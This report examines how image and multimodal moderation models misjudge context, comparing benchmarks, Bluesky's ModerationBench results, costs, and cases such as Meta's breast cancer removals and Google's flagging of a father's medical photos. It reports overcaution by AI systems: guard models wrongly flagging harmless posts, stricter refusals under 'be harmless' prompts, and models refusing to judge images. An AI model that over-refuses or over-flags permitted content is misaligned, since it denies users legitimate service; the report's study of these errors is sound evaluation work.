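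In *SafetyPairs*, the most common error by far was labeling both images in a pair safe. Most failures were therefore missed violations, so the low accuracy is not evidence of frequent false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that the models flagged between 5% and 22% of the safe images. Ranking the models by false positives alone would put InternVL3 14B first, at 5%, even though it caught only 21% of the unsafe images and had the lowest accuracy.

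Pair scores don't show why a model failed. The researchers found that LLaVA 1.5 made more mistakes when its image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, gave the two images very similar embeddings. Some of its failures may therefore be errors of perception, because the rest of the model can't tell two images apart if the encoder loses the detail that distinguishes them.

### Changing the words around an image

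Other tests use the text that comes with a picture. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMSafeAware, a set of 1,500 image-sentence pairs. In 1,000 of them, the image and the sentence are harmless separately but harmful together. In the other 500, the over-safety part, at least one of the two looks harmful by itself but the pair is harmless. The request "Print the first chapter" is a problem beside a copyrighted book but harmless beside one in the public domain.

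Three annotators judged the image alone, the sentence alone and then the two together. Wang and colleagues discarded the 4.7% of combinations where the majority's answers didn't fit the design. They then asked nine models whether each sentence was safe, given the image. Claude-3, from early 2024, recognised all of the typical unsafe combinations but only 1.1% of the innocent ones, of which people recognised 95.2%. Claude-3's overall accuracy of 66.7% was the highest of the nine, but a program that called everything unsafe would have done equally well, since two thirds of the collection is unsafe.

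Wang and colleagues also told four of the models to be harmless and answer safely. All four caught more of the unsafe combinations and wrongly rejected more of the innocent ones. The instruction worked much like a lower threshold, since it made the models stricter but no better at telling the two apart.

Newer guard models still do badly on the innocent combinations. *MULTI2AV-SAFETY* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the 428 publicly available ones. False positive rates ranged from 42.5% for PerceptGuard, the paper's own model, to 78.3% for Nemotron-Guard-3.5. The researchers also tested three of the models on 550 easier inputs, which they made by removing the harmful parts from requests designed to produce harmful videos.

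| Model | Easier harmless inputs flagged | MMSafeAware's innocent combinations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| PerceptGuard | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 10.2% | 65.0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 24.0% | 66.6% |

A customer who saw only the first column would expect PerceptGuard to flag one harmless input in twelve, but it flags more than two in five when the harmlessness depends on combining picture and text. PerceptGuard probably doesn't outperform the other two models just by being more lenient, because it also caught 86% of the harmful requests in the researchers' main test, compared with 72% for GuardReasoner-Omni and 61% for Qwen3-Omni. But Jiang and colleagues did not report how the models handled MMSafeAware's unsafe combinations, and a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly on the 428 harmless inputs.

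The 42.5% is also a poor estimate for medical photographs, because none of the twelve types of innocent combination is specifically about nudity or medicine. They include homonyms, fictional characters' privacy and insults aimed at nonsensical groups. The test therefore measures whether a model can combine two sources of information more than whether it can recognize a breast examination.

*RuleSafe-VL* comes closer to the case of the parent and the doctor. By design, it includes 1,248 combinations of image and text that don't contain enough information for a decision, 360 of them about nudity or sexual content. The image and text then stay fixed while a statement is added about the audience (general or children) and the purpose (medical, educational, public safety or none). Experts decide the right outcome for each version. A model gets credit for a case only if it is right about every version.

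The best model managed this for 35.4% of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 30.0%, while two trained people averaged 84.2% on a smaller sample. A model that ignores the stated purpose can still be right about many individual versions, but it will fail every case in which the purpose changes the answer. The task is easier than real moderation because the model is told the purpose as fact, whereas a platform would usually have only the user's word for it, if anything.

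### Crossing two images with two captions

A pair that changes only the image or only the text can't show whether a model uses both. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each of two images with each of two requests. In its example, the images are close-ups of a lifting sling, one of which shows damage. One user wants to lift something with the sling, and another wants to use it in a lesson without any load. The damage makes the lift dangerous but doesn't matter in the lesson.

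The same design would suit nudity. Suppose a rule allows nudity for medical purposes, forbids it for sexual purposes and permits flirtation when everyone is dressed. One photograph shows an adult woman's bare breast, and another shows the same woman in a coat. Each photograph appears once with a clinical caption and once with a sexual one. These are the right answers:

| | "Should a doctor look at this lump?" | "Message me if you like what you see" |
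|---|---|---|
| Bare breast | Accept | Flag |
| Woman in a coat | Accept | Accept |

He and colleagues summarise such a table with a single number. A risky combination scores 1 and a safe one scores 0. For the bare breast, switching from the clinical to the sexual caption raises the score from 0 to 1. For the coat, the score stays at 0. The summary number is the difference between these two changes, (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A nonzero value means that the effect of the words depends on the picture.

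A context-blind model would flag both pictures of the breast and neither picture of the coat. The next table compares this strategy with other simple ones.

| Strategy | Right answers | Acceptable posts flagged | All four right |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Use only the picture | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | No |
| Use only the caption | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | No |
| Flag nothing | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | No |
| Flag everything | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 | No |
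| Combine picture and caption | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | Yes |

The context-blind model gets three of the four answers right, missing only the case of the woman asking about a lump. If researchers give credit only when all four answers are right, the model scores zero on every group of this kind, whereas guessing by coin toss would succeed on one group in sixteen on average.

A model could still pass this test by allowing any image whose caption mentions a doctor. To detect this, researchers would need to add an image that the rule forbids under every caption, such as one of a sexual act, and check that the model still flags it when the caption uses clinical words.

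JudiBench, the collection by He and colleagues, contains 123 groups of four, and the researchers settled all the risk labels in 120 of them. Models choose one of four actions: allow the request, answer with a warning, ask for clarification, or refuse. JudiAct, the guard model that He and colleagues trained for the task, chose the correct action for all four items in 49 groups. Qwen3-VL-4B, the general model it was built on, did so in 27 groups, and the larger Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 34.

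JudiAct's large apparent improvement in judging context came from the easier groups. In half of the 120 groups, the request has the same effect on the risk whichever picture comes with it, and JudiAct got 29 of these right, against 9 and 12 for the general models. In the other 60, where the effect depends on the picture, the published percentages imply that JudiAct got 20 right, the 4B model 18 and the 8B model 22. JudiAct identified the combined risk correctly throughout 19 of those 60 groups, while neither general model did so in any of them. It seems to have become better at recognising the interaction without yet choosing better actions as a result.

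### Edited images, disagreeing annotators and different policies

In *SafetyPairs*, the unsafe image is the original and the safe one is always an edited version. A classifier trained on such pairs could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety, a clue that real uploads don't have. The researchers did find that adding edited images to the training data helped small classifiers judge ordinary LlavaGuard images, so the classifiers learned something more useful than that. A stricter test would also include unsafe images with an irrelevant edit, such as a change to the colour of a wall.

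The editing may also make a test unfairly hard. Qu and colleagues found that AI-generated pictures in UnsafeBench tend to be noisier and more complex than real ones, and that classifiers trained on real photographs, such as NudeNet, did worse on them. Edited photographs probably differ less from real ones than wholly generated pictures do, but error rates on them may still not apply to unedited photographs. Real posts, such as the Bluesky posts in ModerationBench, avoid this problem but rarely come in matched pairs.

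Annotators don't always agree about the right answer either. On UnsafeBench, their agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For JudiBench and its training data, two annotators independently chose the same action in 85.5% of cases, before others settled the disputes. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) points out that most moderation benchmarks merge differing labels into a single correct answer. A model that agrees with a reasonable minority is then scored as wrong.

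Label errors have a larger effect under strict scoring. If 5% of the labels were wrong, independently of one another, a perfect model would match all four labels in only about 81% of the groups (0.95⁴). Researchers can reduce the problem by discarding doubtful cases, and *RuleSafe-VL* leaves out those that experts still found ambiguous after review. But a platform can't discard its doubtful cases, and pictures that need context are probably overrepresented among them.

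The right answer also changes with the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports that none of the images in SafeEditBench's 62 edited pairs is unsafe under the most permissive of its five policies, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest. Every flag under the most permissive policy is therefore a false positive, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged about 53% of the images under that policy. Its prompt included the policy, so it seems to have classified many of these images by its own standard of harm instead.

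### The test that outsiders cannot run

No public test of this kind covers the most serious errors, such as those that led Google to report the two fathers. A matched pair would need an innocent photograph of an unclothed child and an abusive one that closely resembles it. Qu and colleagues note that CSAM is illegal to view or own, and UnsafeBench contains none. Panchal and colleagues say they used none at any stage of developing KidsNanny, a filter meant to protect children, so they ran its main test on a general collection of sexual images.

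The innocent images are also hard to collect. Researchers would have to ask parents for intimate photographs of children who are too young to consent, store them securely, and explain to any service that scans the files why they have them. Releasing the photographs publicly would let other researchers repeat the test, but it would also expose the children to strangers.

Image editing can't fill the gap. The *SafetyPairs* method starts from an unsafe image, which outsiders are not allowed to possess in this case. Editing a family photograph into an abusive version instead would create new abuse imagery.

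Researchers can use images of adults as a stand-in for images of children, comparing clinical photographs with pornography that shows the same parts of the body. This would test whether a model responds to medical context at all. It would not establish an error rate for children, because a child abuse detector has to account for age and may flag any nudity once it classifies the person as young.

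An organisation with lawful access to confirmed CSAM, such as Thorn, could build a better test by collecting family and medical photographs with the parents' permission and matching them as closely as possible with abusive images. It could then publish the share of pairs that its classifier gets right and keep the images private. Outsiders would have to trust the labels and the matching unless an independent auditor could inspect them.

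## Whether multimodal models judge context better

People did far better than the models on the matched tests, but a platform can't have a person review every upload. Platforms usually have a classifier already, so they need to know whether a vision-language model would make fewer mistakes than that classifier on real posts, and what switching would cost.

### What a vision-language model adds

An image-only classifier can't read the words "how to check for lumps" printed across the photograph in a health charity's breast-examination guide. Panchal and colleagues make this point about threats written inside a picture, but it applies equally to words that show a picture is harmless. A vision-language model can read such words in the picture or in a caption, apply a written exception for medical nudity, and give a reason for its verdict.

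Some models that accept both images and text make little use of the combination. ShieldGemma-2's developers excluded from its scope any harm that arises only from words and picture together. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guard models on six image collections and reports that hateful memes were the hardest for every model, with no F1 score above 0.87. To understand a meme, a model has to relate the text to the picture, as it would with the charity's guide.

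Written exceptions are also harder for models than visible content. In one *RuleSafe-VL* task, models identify which basic rules apply to a post. Some rules describe the post's content, while others concern its purpose, such as raising awareness. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | Rules about content | Rules about purpose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 | 82.5 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 67.4 |
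| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4 | 41.7 |
| LlavaGuard | 83.7 | 35.9 |

LlavaGuard, the only guard model in this task, scored highest of all nine models on content and second lowest on purpose. Such a system would recognise the bare breast in the charity's guide but often overlook the reason for showing it. The large general models' scores drop much less between content and purpose, so these models seem to have made progress on judging purpose, which is the part of the problem that matters here.

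### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

Majumdar and colleagues asked each model for its reasons in a follow-up message, after it had given its verdict. The model then writes an explanation that fits that verdict, and it could probably have written an equally fluent one for the opposite verdict. One post in their study said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and quoted Bluesky's rule against promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 passed it and quoted the passage that protects provocative political opinion. Both quotations are relevant, so we can't tell from them why the models reached their verdicts.

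These two models cited more similar rules when they agreed on a verdict (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they disagreed (0.58). We would expect this if the rules determined the verdicts, but also if each model reached its verdict some other way and then cited a rule to support it.

Prompting the model for its reason before the verdict helps only partly, because the verdict can still depend on anything else in the image as well as on the explanation. Researchers can check the explanation better by changing the detail it mentions. If the stated reason for passing a photograph is a gloved hand, they can crop out the hand and see whether the verdict changes.

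Reasoning in writing doesn't reliably improve models' verdicts either. *RuleSafe-VL* asked models to work through the rules before deciding whether a post contained enough information to judge. This changed their scores by between −4.4 and +2.2 points compared with answering directly.

### Random posts on Bluesky

The best comparison with a working platform is ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026. It contains 4,000 Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, divided equally among a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations, which are meant to be safe. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements.

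Bluesky's own system sends pictures to a commercial classifier called Hive and applies fixed thresholds to the scores. For example, it adds the label "porn" when the score for sexual activity reaches 0.90. Staff assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

The researchers gave the vision-language models each post's text and images with Bluesky's written policy. On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. GPT-5.6 Terra had 0.31 and 0.58, and Bluesky's system had 1.00 and 0.12. These fractions are easier to compare as numbers of posts:

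| System | Right flags | Wrong flags | Harmful posts missed | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 8 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 19 | 9 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 0 | 21 | 0.22 |

The researchers judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe, but the published scores fit 24, apparently because about a dozen posts were not scored. The table therefore uses 24. With 27, Gemini would have about 15 wrong flags and GPT about 35.

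Gemini's F1 score is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system. It caught 13 more harmful posts, but it also wrongly flagged 13 posts, while Bluesky's system wrongly flagged none. GPT's F1 score is nearly double that of Bluesky's system, but it made almost three wrong flags for each extra harmful post it caught. Every model in the table has a better overall score than the system it would replace, but is worse for anyone worried mainly about false positives.

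Bluesky's perfect precision is weak evidence because it rests on three flags. A system whose flags were right 40% of the time would still get all three right about once in sixteen tries. The researchers judged 16% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled to be safe. This shows that Bluesky's real error rate isn't zero, but 16% is not the overall rate, because that subset has equal numbers of posts from nine labels.

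Bluesky users published 1.14 billion posts in the ten months of the study, or about 3.7 million a day. At the rate in the table, Gemini would wrongly flag about 50,000 posts a day. Because this estimate is based on only 13 errors, the true figure could plausibly be between 26,000 and 84,000. Many of these errors would lead to an unwarranted label rather than a removal, because Bluesky allows adult content that carries the right label.

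Many of the wrong flags in ModerationBench would also have nothing to do with images. When the researchers guided ten models with examples instead of rules, "rude" accounted for 43% of all wrong flags on random posts. ModerationBench measures how well a model applies a whole policy to whole posts, so its error rates are not rates of context errors on images.

### Posts that resemble harmful ones

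The posts that resemble labelled ones come closer to testing how well a model judges context. Majumdar and colleagues found them by comparing embeddings and taking, for each labelled post, the most similar one that Bluesky had not labelled. About 35% of these posts broke the rules, and Gemini caught 87% of those violations. This is the clearest improvement in the study, but Bluesky was certain to score zero because the researchers chose only posts it had not labelled.

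The rest of the subset consists of acceptable posts that look or read like harmful ones. The shares in this table follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Safe random posts flagged | Safe look-alikes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 | 2.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.2% | 18% |

Even the best model flagged acceptable posts that resembled harmful ones eight or nine times as often as acceptable posts chosen at random. The older image classifiers' false positives were also concentrated among acceptable images that resembled harmful ones, which an average such as Meta's 13% would not show.

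The labelled posts allow a more direct comparison with the old system. The researchers judged about 160 of them safe, which makes these Bluesky's false positives. The published scores imply that Gemini flagged roughly two thirds of them too, and GPT nearly three quarters. Switching to Gemini would therefore have avoided only about a third of these errors. Some of these cases are debatable, and staff rather than software applied some of the labels, but the old and new systems clearly make many of the same mistakes.

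None of the four models flagged anything in the subset from verified organisations, which covered 194 accounts of news media, universities, governments, scientific bodies and charities. This supports a false positive rate below about 0.3% for such posts, but provides very little evidence about family or medical photographs. The researchers had also removed every post with a Bluesky label before drawing the sample, so if Hive had flagged a health ministry's breast-examination guide, the guide would not have been used to test the other models.

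Bluesky's rules also allow few such exceptions. The detailed version given to the models labels any visible female nipple "nudity", with no medical exemption. It labels a woman in a sports bra with nothing over it "sexual", and an autopsy photograph "graphic media". A model that follows these rules will flag a breast-examination guide and be scored as correct. ModerationBench can't show whether the same model would apply a medical exception on a platform that has one.

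### Written rules and examples

Majumdar and colleagues tried explaining a platform's policy to models both by stating the rules and by showing past decisions. Adding detailed rules to the short label definitions roughly halved the flagging, but for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, about 95% of verdicts on random posts stayed the same at every level of detail. The rules mainly affected a small group of borderline posts.

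Some of the flags that disappeared under the detailed rules were probably correct. Gemma 4 ended with 38 flags, 16 of them correct. If it had started with 76 flags and the same 16 correct ones, its F1 score would have risen by about 60%, but the researchers report gains of at most 25%.

For the other approach, the researchers gave each model the short definitions, ten labelled posts for each type of harm and ten safe posts. "Prototypical" examples, the posts closest to the average for each label, gave the best results. With these, GPT's correct flags rose from 14 to 21, but its wrong flags rose from 31 to 56. Its F1 score still rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.42. Gemma 4's correct and wrong flags also both rose, while Gemini's results hardly changed.

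Across ten models, the average false positive rate rose from 13.6% to 28.7% when the researchers replaced prototypical examples with ones that closely resembled the post being judged. For each label, they retrieved the ten most similar past posts. Gemma 3 flagged 28% of random posts with the prototypical examples and 55% with the similar ones.

The likely reason is that similar examples lead the model to classify images by appearance. It would see a holiday photograph of someone in swimwear alongside the sexual pictures that most resembled it. The safe examples all came from verified organisations, so even the closest of them might look quite different from the photograph. Gemma 3's wrong flags for sexual content rose from 30 to 176. A platform trying this method on medical pictures would do better to pair each harmful example with an acceptable one that looks like it.

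### Guard models against general models

Majumdar and colleagues compared two guard models with the general models they derive from, and the guard models did worse on ModerationBench. The counts below again follow from the published scores on random posts.

| Model | Right flags | Wrong flags | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Scout (base) | 20 | 46 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, own rules | 10 | 104 | 15.3% |
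| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's rules | 12 | 62 | 4.5% |
| Mistral (base) | 21 | 75 | 1.6% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's rules | 23 | 315 | 7.3% |

Llama Guard 4 made more wrong flags than Scout and missed more harm, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the gap. Its developers trained it to screen users' requests and chatbots' answers for a fixed list of harms that doesn't match Bluesky's labels. Giving it Bluesky's policy removed 42 wrong flags, but the model still partly applied its old categories. It often passed non-sexual nudity, which Bluesky's rules cover, because it classified the nudity as not explicit. The researchers conclude that training on one set of rules had made the model harder to steer with another.

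Shieldstral has a different problem because its developers designed it to follow whatever policy it receives. It caught nearly all the harmful posts but wrongly flagged about a third of the safe ones. This may be partly because the researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one per type of harm, and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. If each question had an independent 4% chance of wrongly flagging a safe post, ten questions would flag 34% of safe posts. A higher threshold might remove many of these errors.

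Song and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with their own guard model. They tested whether models change their verdict on an image when the policy changes, and gave credit only if a model was right under both the policy that allows the image and the one that blocks it. Their guard model scored 72.1%, compared with 50.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 45.5% for GPT-5.4, 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.6% for Llama Guard 4.

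The difference seems to lie in the training. Song and colleagues showed their model the same image under an allowing policy and a blocking one, and added a penalty of

max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow)),

where *s* is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy and *m* is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy produces a score at least *m* higher than the allowing one. Because the image is identical, the model can't satisfy this by recognising nudity. It has to use the policy. Without this term, the model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

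The same researchers designed the test and the model, and half the test uses policies from the training data, so the test favours the model. But the model also scored 70.4% on policies outside its training data. On UnsafeBench, which has a single fixed policy, it led the next best guard model by less than two points. A guard model can thus learn to apply exceptions if its training requires it to, but most guard models apparently haven't been trained this way.

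### Exceptions for medicine, education and art

The tests by Song and colleagues include written exceptions for medical and artistic nudity but few medical cases. The policy that allows nudity only for medicine and education appears in the half of the test with unfamiliar policies, where only 66 of the 1,000 cases are in the nudity category. A model could do badly on all 66 with little effect on its overall score.

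The researchers also treat medical purpose as something visible. Three vision-language models voted on whether each picture was a medical illustration, an anatomical chart or other health material. A textbook diagram would pass easily, but a parent's photograph of a rash might not, because it shows a child at home.

The parent would face another obstacle, because four of the five nudity policies in the test block child nudity without exception. Under those four, flagging the photograph is correct, and a better model would flag it more consistently. Only the medical policy could allow the photograph, and only if the voting models recognised its purpose.

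*RuleSafe-VL* avoids the problem of visibility by stating the purpose in words, but it also includes few medical purposes. Of the 628 statements of purpose and audience added to its nudity cases, 250 specify education and only five specify medicine. The low scores from these tests, reported in the last section, are therefore reasonable evidence about educational nudity but provide almost no evidence about medical photographs. Both studies used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have appeared since.

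Stating the rules more explicitly made little difference. When researchers broke the policy into its basic rules and spelled out how these interact, models' ability to recognise missing information changed by between −3.8 and +5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 got worse. This fits the ModerationBench finding that detailed rules help models on borderline posts, but it also suggests that a better-written policy can only help so much.

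### Several pictures at once

A set of pictures can supply context that a single picture lacks. If a photograph of a rash comes with photographs of a tube of ointment and an appointment card, the medical purpose is fairly clear. But a model can also wrongly infer harm from a combination of innocent pictures.

The July 2026 study *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* also tested general models on its 287 harmful sets of innocent-looking pictures and 287 safe sets. One harmful set shows loose pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose.

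| Model | Harmful sets flagged | Safe sets flagged | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 33% | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 19% | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% | 69 |
| MiShield-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 |

Claude caught the largest share of harmful sets, but it also flagged a third of the safe ones. It was the worst of the four models at telling harmful sets from safe ones by the subtraction measure used earlier for art. GPT-5.4 missed a quarter of the harmful sets but wrongly flagged far fewer safe ones. A platform that chose between these two models by recall alone would pick Claude and get about five times as many false positives.

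A model's strictness can depend on how it receives the pictures. When the researchers merged each set into a single image, without changing the pictures or their meaning, Claude flagged only 9% of the safe sets, but its recall fell from 94% to 64%.

The study's own model, MiShield-8B, did best, but it had been trained on a few thousand sets of the same kind, half of them safe. Its advantage nearly disappeared on single pictures, where its accuracy on UnsafeBench was 78%, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4.

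The wrong flags often came from linking things that had no real connection. GPT-5.4 interpreted pictures of collectible tickets, cash and handwritten records as an illegal deal, when they were consistent with a hobbyist's sale. Earlier vision-language models had the same weakness. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that, when asked what a picture might suggest, invented a story about a conflict between social norms and private desires. A model that looks for hidden meaning may catch more disguised harm, but it could also wrongly flag parents who have several photographs of an undressed child.

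### Who gets the wrong flags

A lower average error rate would not help everyone equally if the new models treated groups of people differently. The older LAION classifier flagged women far more often than men in ordinary web pictures. One might hope that a model that understands the scene better would avoid this disparity.

*Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, April 2026) compared older classifiers of this type with vision-language models that follow instructions and explain their decisions. The study used captioned web pictures annotated with people's apparent gender and calculated false positive rates for each gender. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, while two others removed pictures of women more often. Models that reason before answering did not consistently reduce the gap.

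A platform that changed models could therefore shift the errors from women to men without reducing the total. An average across several models would hide this, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The newer models' explanations at least let an auditor look for patterns, such as repeated mentions of clothing when a model flags women, although the stated reason may not be the real one.

### Money, time and refusals

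Majumdar and colleagues paid $41 to run Gemini on all 4,000 posts with the full written policy and $63 to run GPT, or between one and two cents a post. At Bluesky's volume, Gemini would cost about $38,000 a day. Prototypical examples raised the cost for the 4,000 posts to $113 with Gemini and $2,001 with GPT, but Gemini got no better and GPT produced many more wrong flags. Open models avoid these fees but still need expensive hardware. On one high-end graphics processor, Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts with text and images per minute.

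Smaller models can be much faster. The guard model by Song and colleagues took 0.16 seconds per decision, compared with about one second for GPT-5.4 and six for Gemini 3 Flash. Written reasoning takes up much of the time. When Song and colleagues let the general model Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering, its score on changing policies rose from 18.6% to 29.8%, but the time per decision rose from 0.12 seconds to about 13. Training their own guard model to write out its reasoning made it slower and less accurate.

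A model may also refuse to judge an image. In 2025, Bao and colleagues gave an example of an OpenAI model refusing to say whether an image was pornographic. Refusals have become rarer but still occur. With written rules, Gemini refused to judge at most 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. When the prompt included similar past posts, which were sometimes more explicit than the one under review, refusals rose to 11.4%. Half of these refusals concerned porn, sexual content or nudity. When a model refuses, the platform must publish the image unchecked, block it or pay a person to review it.

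It may make more sense to use these models to check existing flags than to scan everything. Bluesky's system labels about 1% of posts, so having Gemini review only those would cost roughly $400 a day. Judging by ModerationBench, for every 1,000 labelled posts, Gemini would correctly clear about 50 of the roughly 160 safe posts and wrongly clear about 25 that break the rules. The exact numbers would differ on live traffic, where some labels are far more common than others. Reviewing only flagged posts would not catch harm that Bluesky's system misses, but it could reduce wrongful flags without creating new ones.

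## Where the missing context lies

Having Gemini check Bluesky's flags helps only when the post contains the reason it is acceptable. In three well-known cases, that reason was in the picture, in common knowledge or in a private conversation. These cases show how much a better model could have changed the outcome.

### A post that stated its purpose

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture with a Portuguese title about the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five of them showed uncovered female nipples. Meta's rule allowed this for breast cancer awareness, but a nudity classifier removed the post. The user had added no separate caption, so all the information needed to classify the post correctly was in the image.

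The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* found that the detection and removal of the post were entirely automated, and that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" at the top left of the picture. The Board accepted that platforms need automation to find possible violations, but objected to software removing posts without adequate human oversight. It recommended that Meta improve its detection of text laid over images and continuously check a representative sample of automated removals. Meta restored the post in early December, after the Board took up the case and more than a month after the awareness campaign ended.

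Meta disputes part of this finding. In its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the company agrees that its classifier was wrong but says the classifier does take overlaid text into account. Meta says it can't train the classifier to pass every image with the words "breast cancer" because people also write them on forbidden pictures to confuse it. It adds that breast cancer posts are rare compared with forbidden nudity, which leaves the classifier few examples to learn from.

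If Meta is right, better text recognition alone would not have prevented the post's removal, because the classifier also had to relate the words to the photographs. Eight labelled symptoms are much harder to fake than a two-word title. Scoring the picture with and without its text could check Meta's account, but neither the Board's decision nor Meta's reply includes such a test.

Meta improved Instagram's recognition of breast cancer context in text in July 2021. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, in 30 days in February and March 2023 the change sent 2,500 more pieces of content to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) gives a figure of 1,000 for 21 March to 18 April 2023. The two periods overlap by a week, so the figures can't simply be added.

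Neither figure is a count of corrected errors, because Meta doesn't say how many of these posts the reviewers allowed. Some of the posts may have been ordinary nudity with a false cancer label. Meta also doesn't say how many genuine awareness posts its software still removed, so readers can't calculate how far the false positive rate fell.

Meta continued to remove breast cancer posts wrongly. It took down 15 that users in 11 countries had published in October and November 2024, and restored them only after the Board asked about them. Six contained illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four showed nipples with captions about the person's experience of cancer. In at least the last four, the captions supplied some of the context, which a model that saw only the image would have missed.

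These 15 cases came from appeals, so they don't show how common the errors are. In 2021 the Board asked for a representative sample, which could show this, but it considers that Meta has not addressed that recommendation.

### A photograph that everyone knew

In 2016, the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted to Facebook seven photographs that had changed the history of warfare. One was Nick Ut's "The Terror of War" from 1972, in which nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc, burned and naked, flees a napalm attack. Facebook deleted the picture and suspended Egeland's account. It then deleted copies posted by the newspaper Aftenposten and by Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg.

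A person made the first decision to remove the post. WAMC's *With 'Napalm Girl,' Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor* (2016), an NPR report, states that a person flagged the post and someone at Facebook deleted it. Toh's *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies* (2016), written with Reuters, also attributes the first removal to a front-line moderator.

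The New Republic blamed algorithms for removing the prime minister's copy. This is possible, since software can remove further copies of a picture that staff have rejected. In its statement reinstating the photo, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Facebook censors iconic image of Vietnamese girl fleeing napalm attack*, Facebook also said it needed time to "adjust these systems". But none of these accounts documents how the later copies were removed.

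Two former employees told Reuters that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove, despite its historical significance, because it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented. A moderator who knew the photograph's history and followed the training would still have deleted it, and so would a model that applied the rule perfectly. Under the rule then in force, the case was a dispute about policy rather than a context-blind false positive.

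Executives overruled the policy soon afterwards. Justin Osofsky, who ran Facebook's community operations, wrote that the significance of such a photograph sometimes outweighs the importance of keeping nudity off the site. By the end of October, Facebook had made what an executive called "a number of policy changes", according to Fortune (2016), and had said it would give more weight to news value. Kate Klonick's *Facebook Under Pressure* (Slate, 2016) treats the episode as an example of how the public pressures platforms.

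Once the rule allows historic images, recognising them matters, and this is easy for a single famous photograph. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* explains that Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have already judged to be violating or acceptable. Software can match new copies against the acceptable ones without using any information about Vietnam. A vision-language model could also recognise famous photographs that are not in a bank.

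A new photograph of a burned child has no history for the model to recognise, so the model would have to rely on who posted it and what they wrote, and either could be misleading. Ut's photograph, too, was unknown before newspapers printed it. Osofsky conceded that there is often "no clear line" between images with historic significance and those without.

### Two fathers and their sons' doctors

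The fullest account of the two fathers' cases is The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). On a Friday night in February 2021, Mark, who asked the newspaper to withhold his surname, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photos to track the problem. His wife called an advice nurse to arrange a video consultation for the next morning, and the nurse asked for pictures. His wife texted several close-ups from his Android phone to her iPhone and uploaded them to the health provider's messaging system. The photos helped a doctor diagnose the problem and prescribe antibiotics.

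Mark's phone had also backed up the pictures to Google, whose classifier for new abuse imagery flagged them. Under Google's procedure, a reviewer would then have checked that they met the US legal definition of CSAM. Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account for "a severe violation of Google's policies". Mark explained the infection in a form requesting a review. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason.

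Google had also reported the material to NCMEC. Within a week of the photographs, San Francisco police searched Mark's Google data under a warrant that covered his internet searches, location history, messages, documents, photographs and videos. Mark learned of this only in December, when the police mailed him copies of the warrants. The investigator had concluded that "no crime occurred" and had tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark appealed to Google again and enclosed the police report. Google refused, and in 2022 it told him that it would permanently delete the account.

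Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, including the record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile carrier. Without the number or the email address, he couldn't receive the security codes he needed to sign in to accounts with other companies. He considered suing but decided it was probably not worth the $7,000 it might cost.

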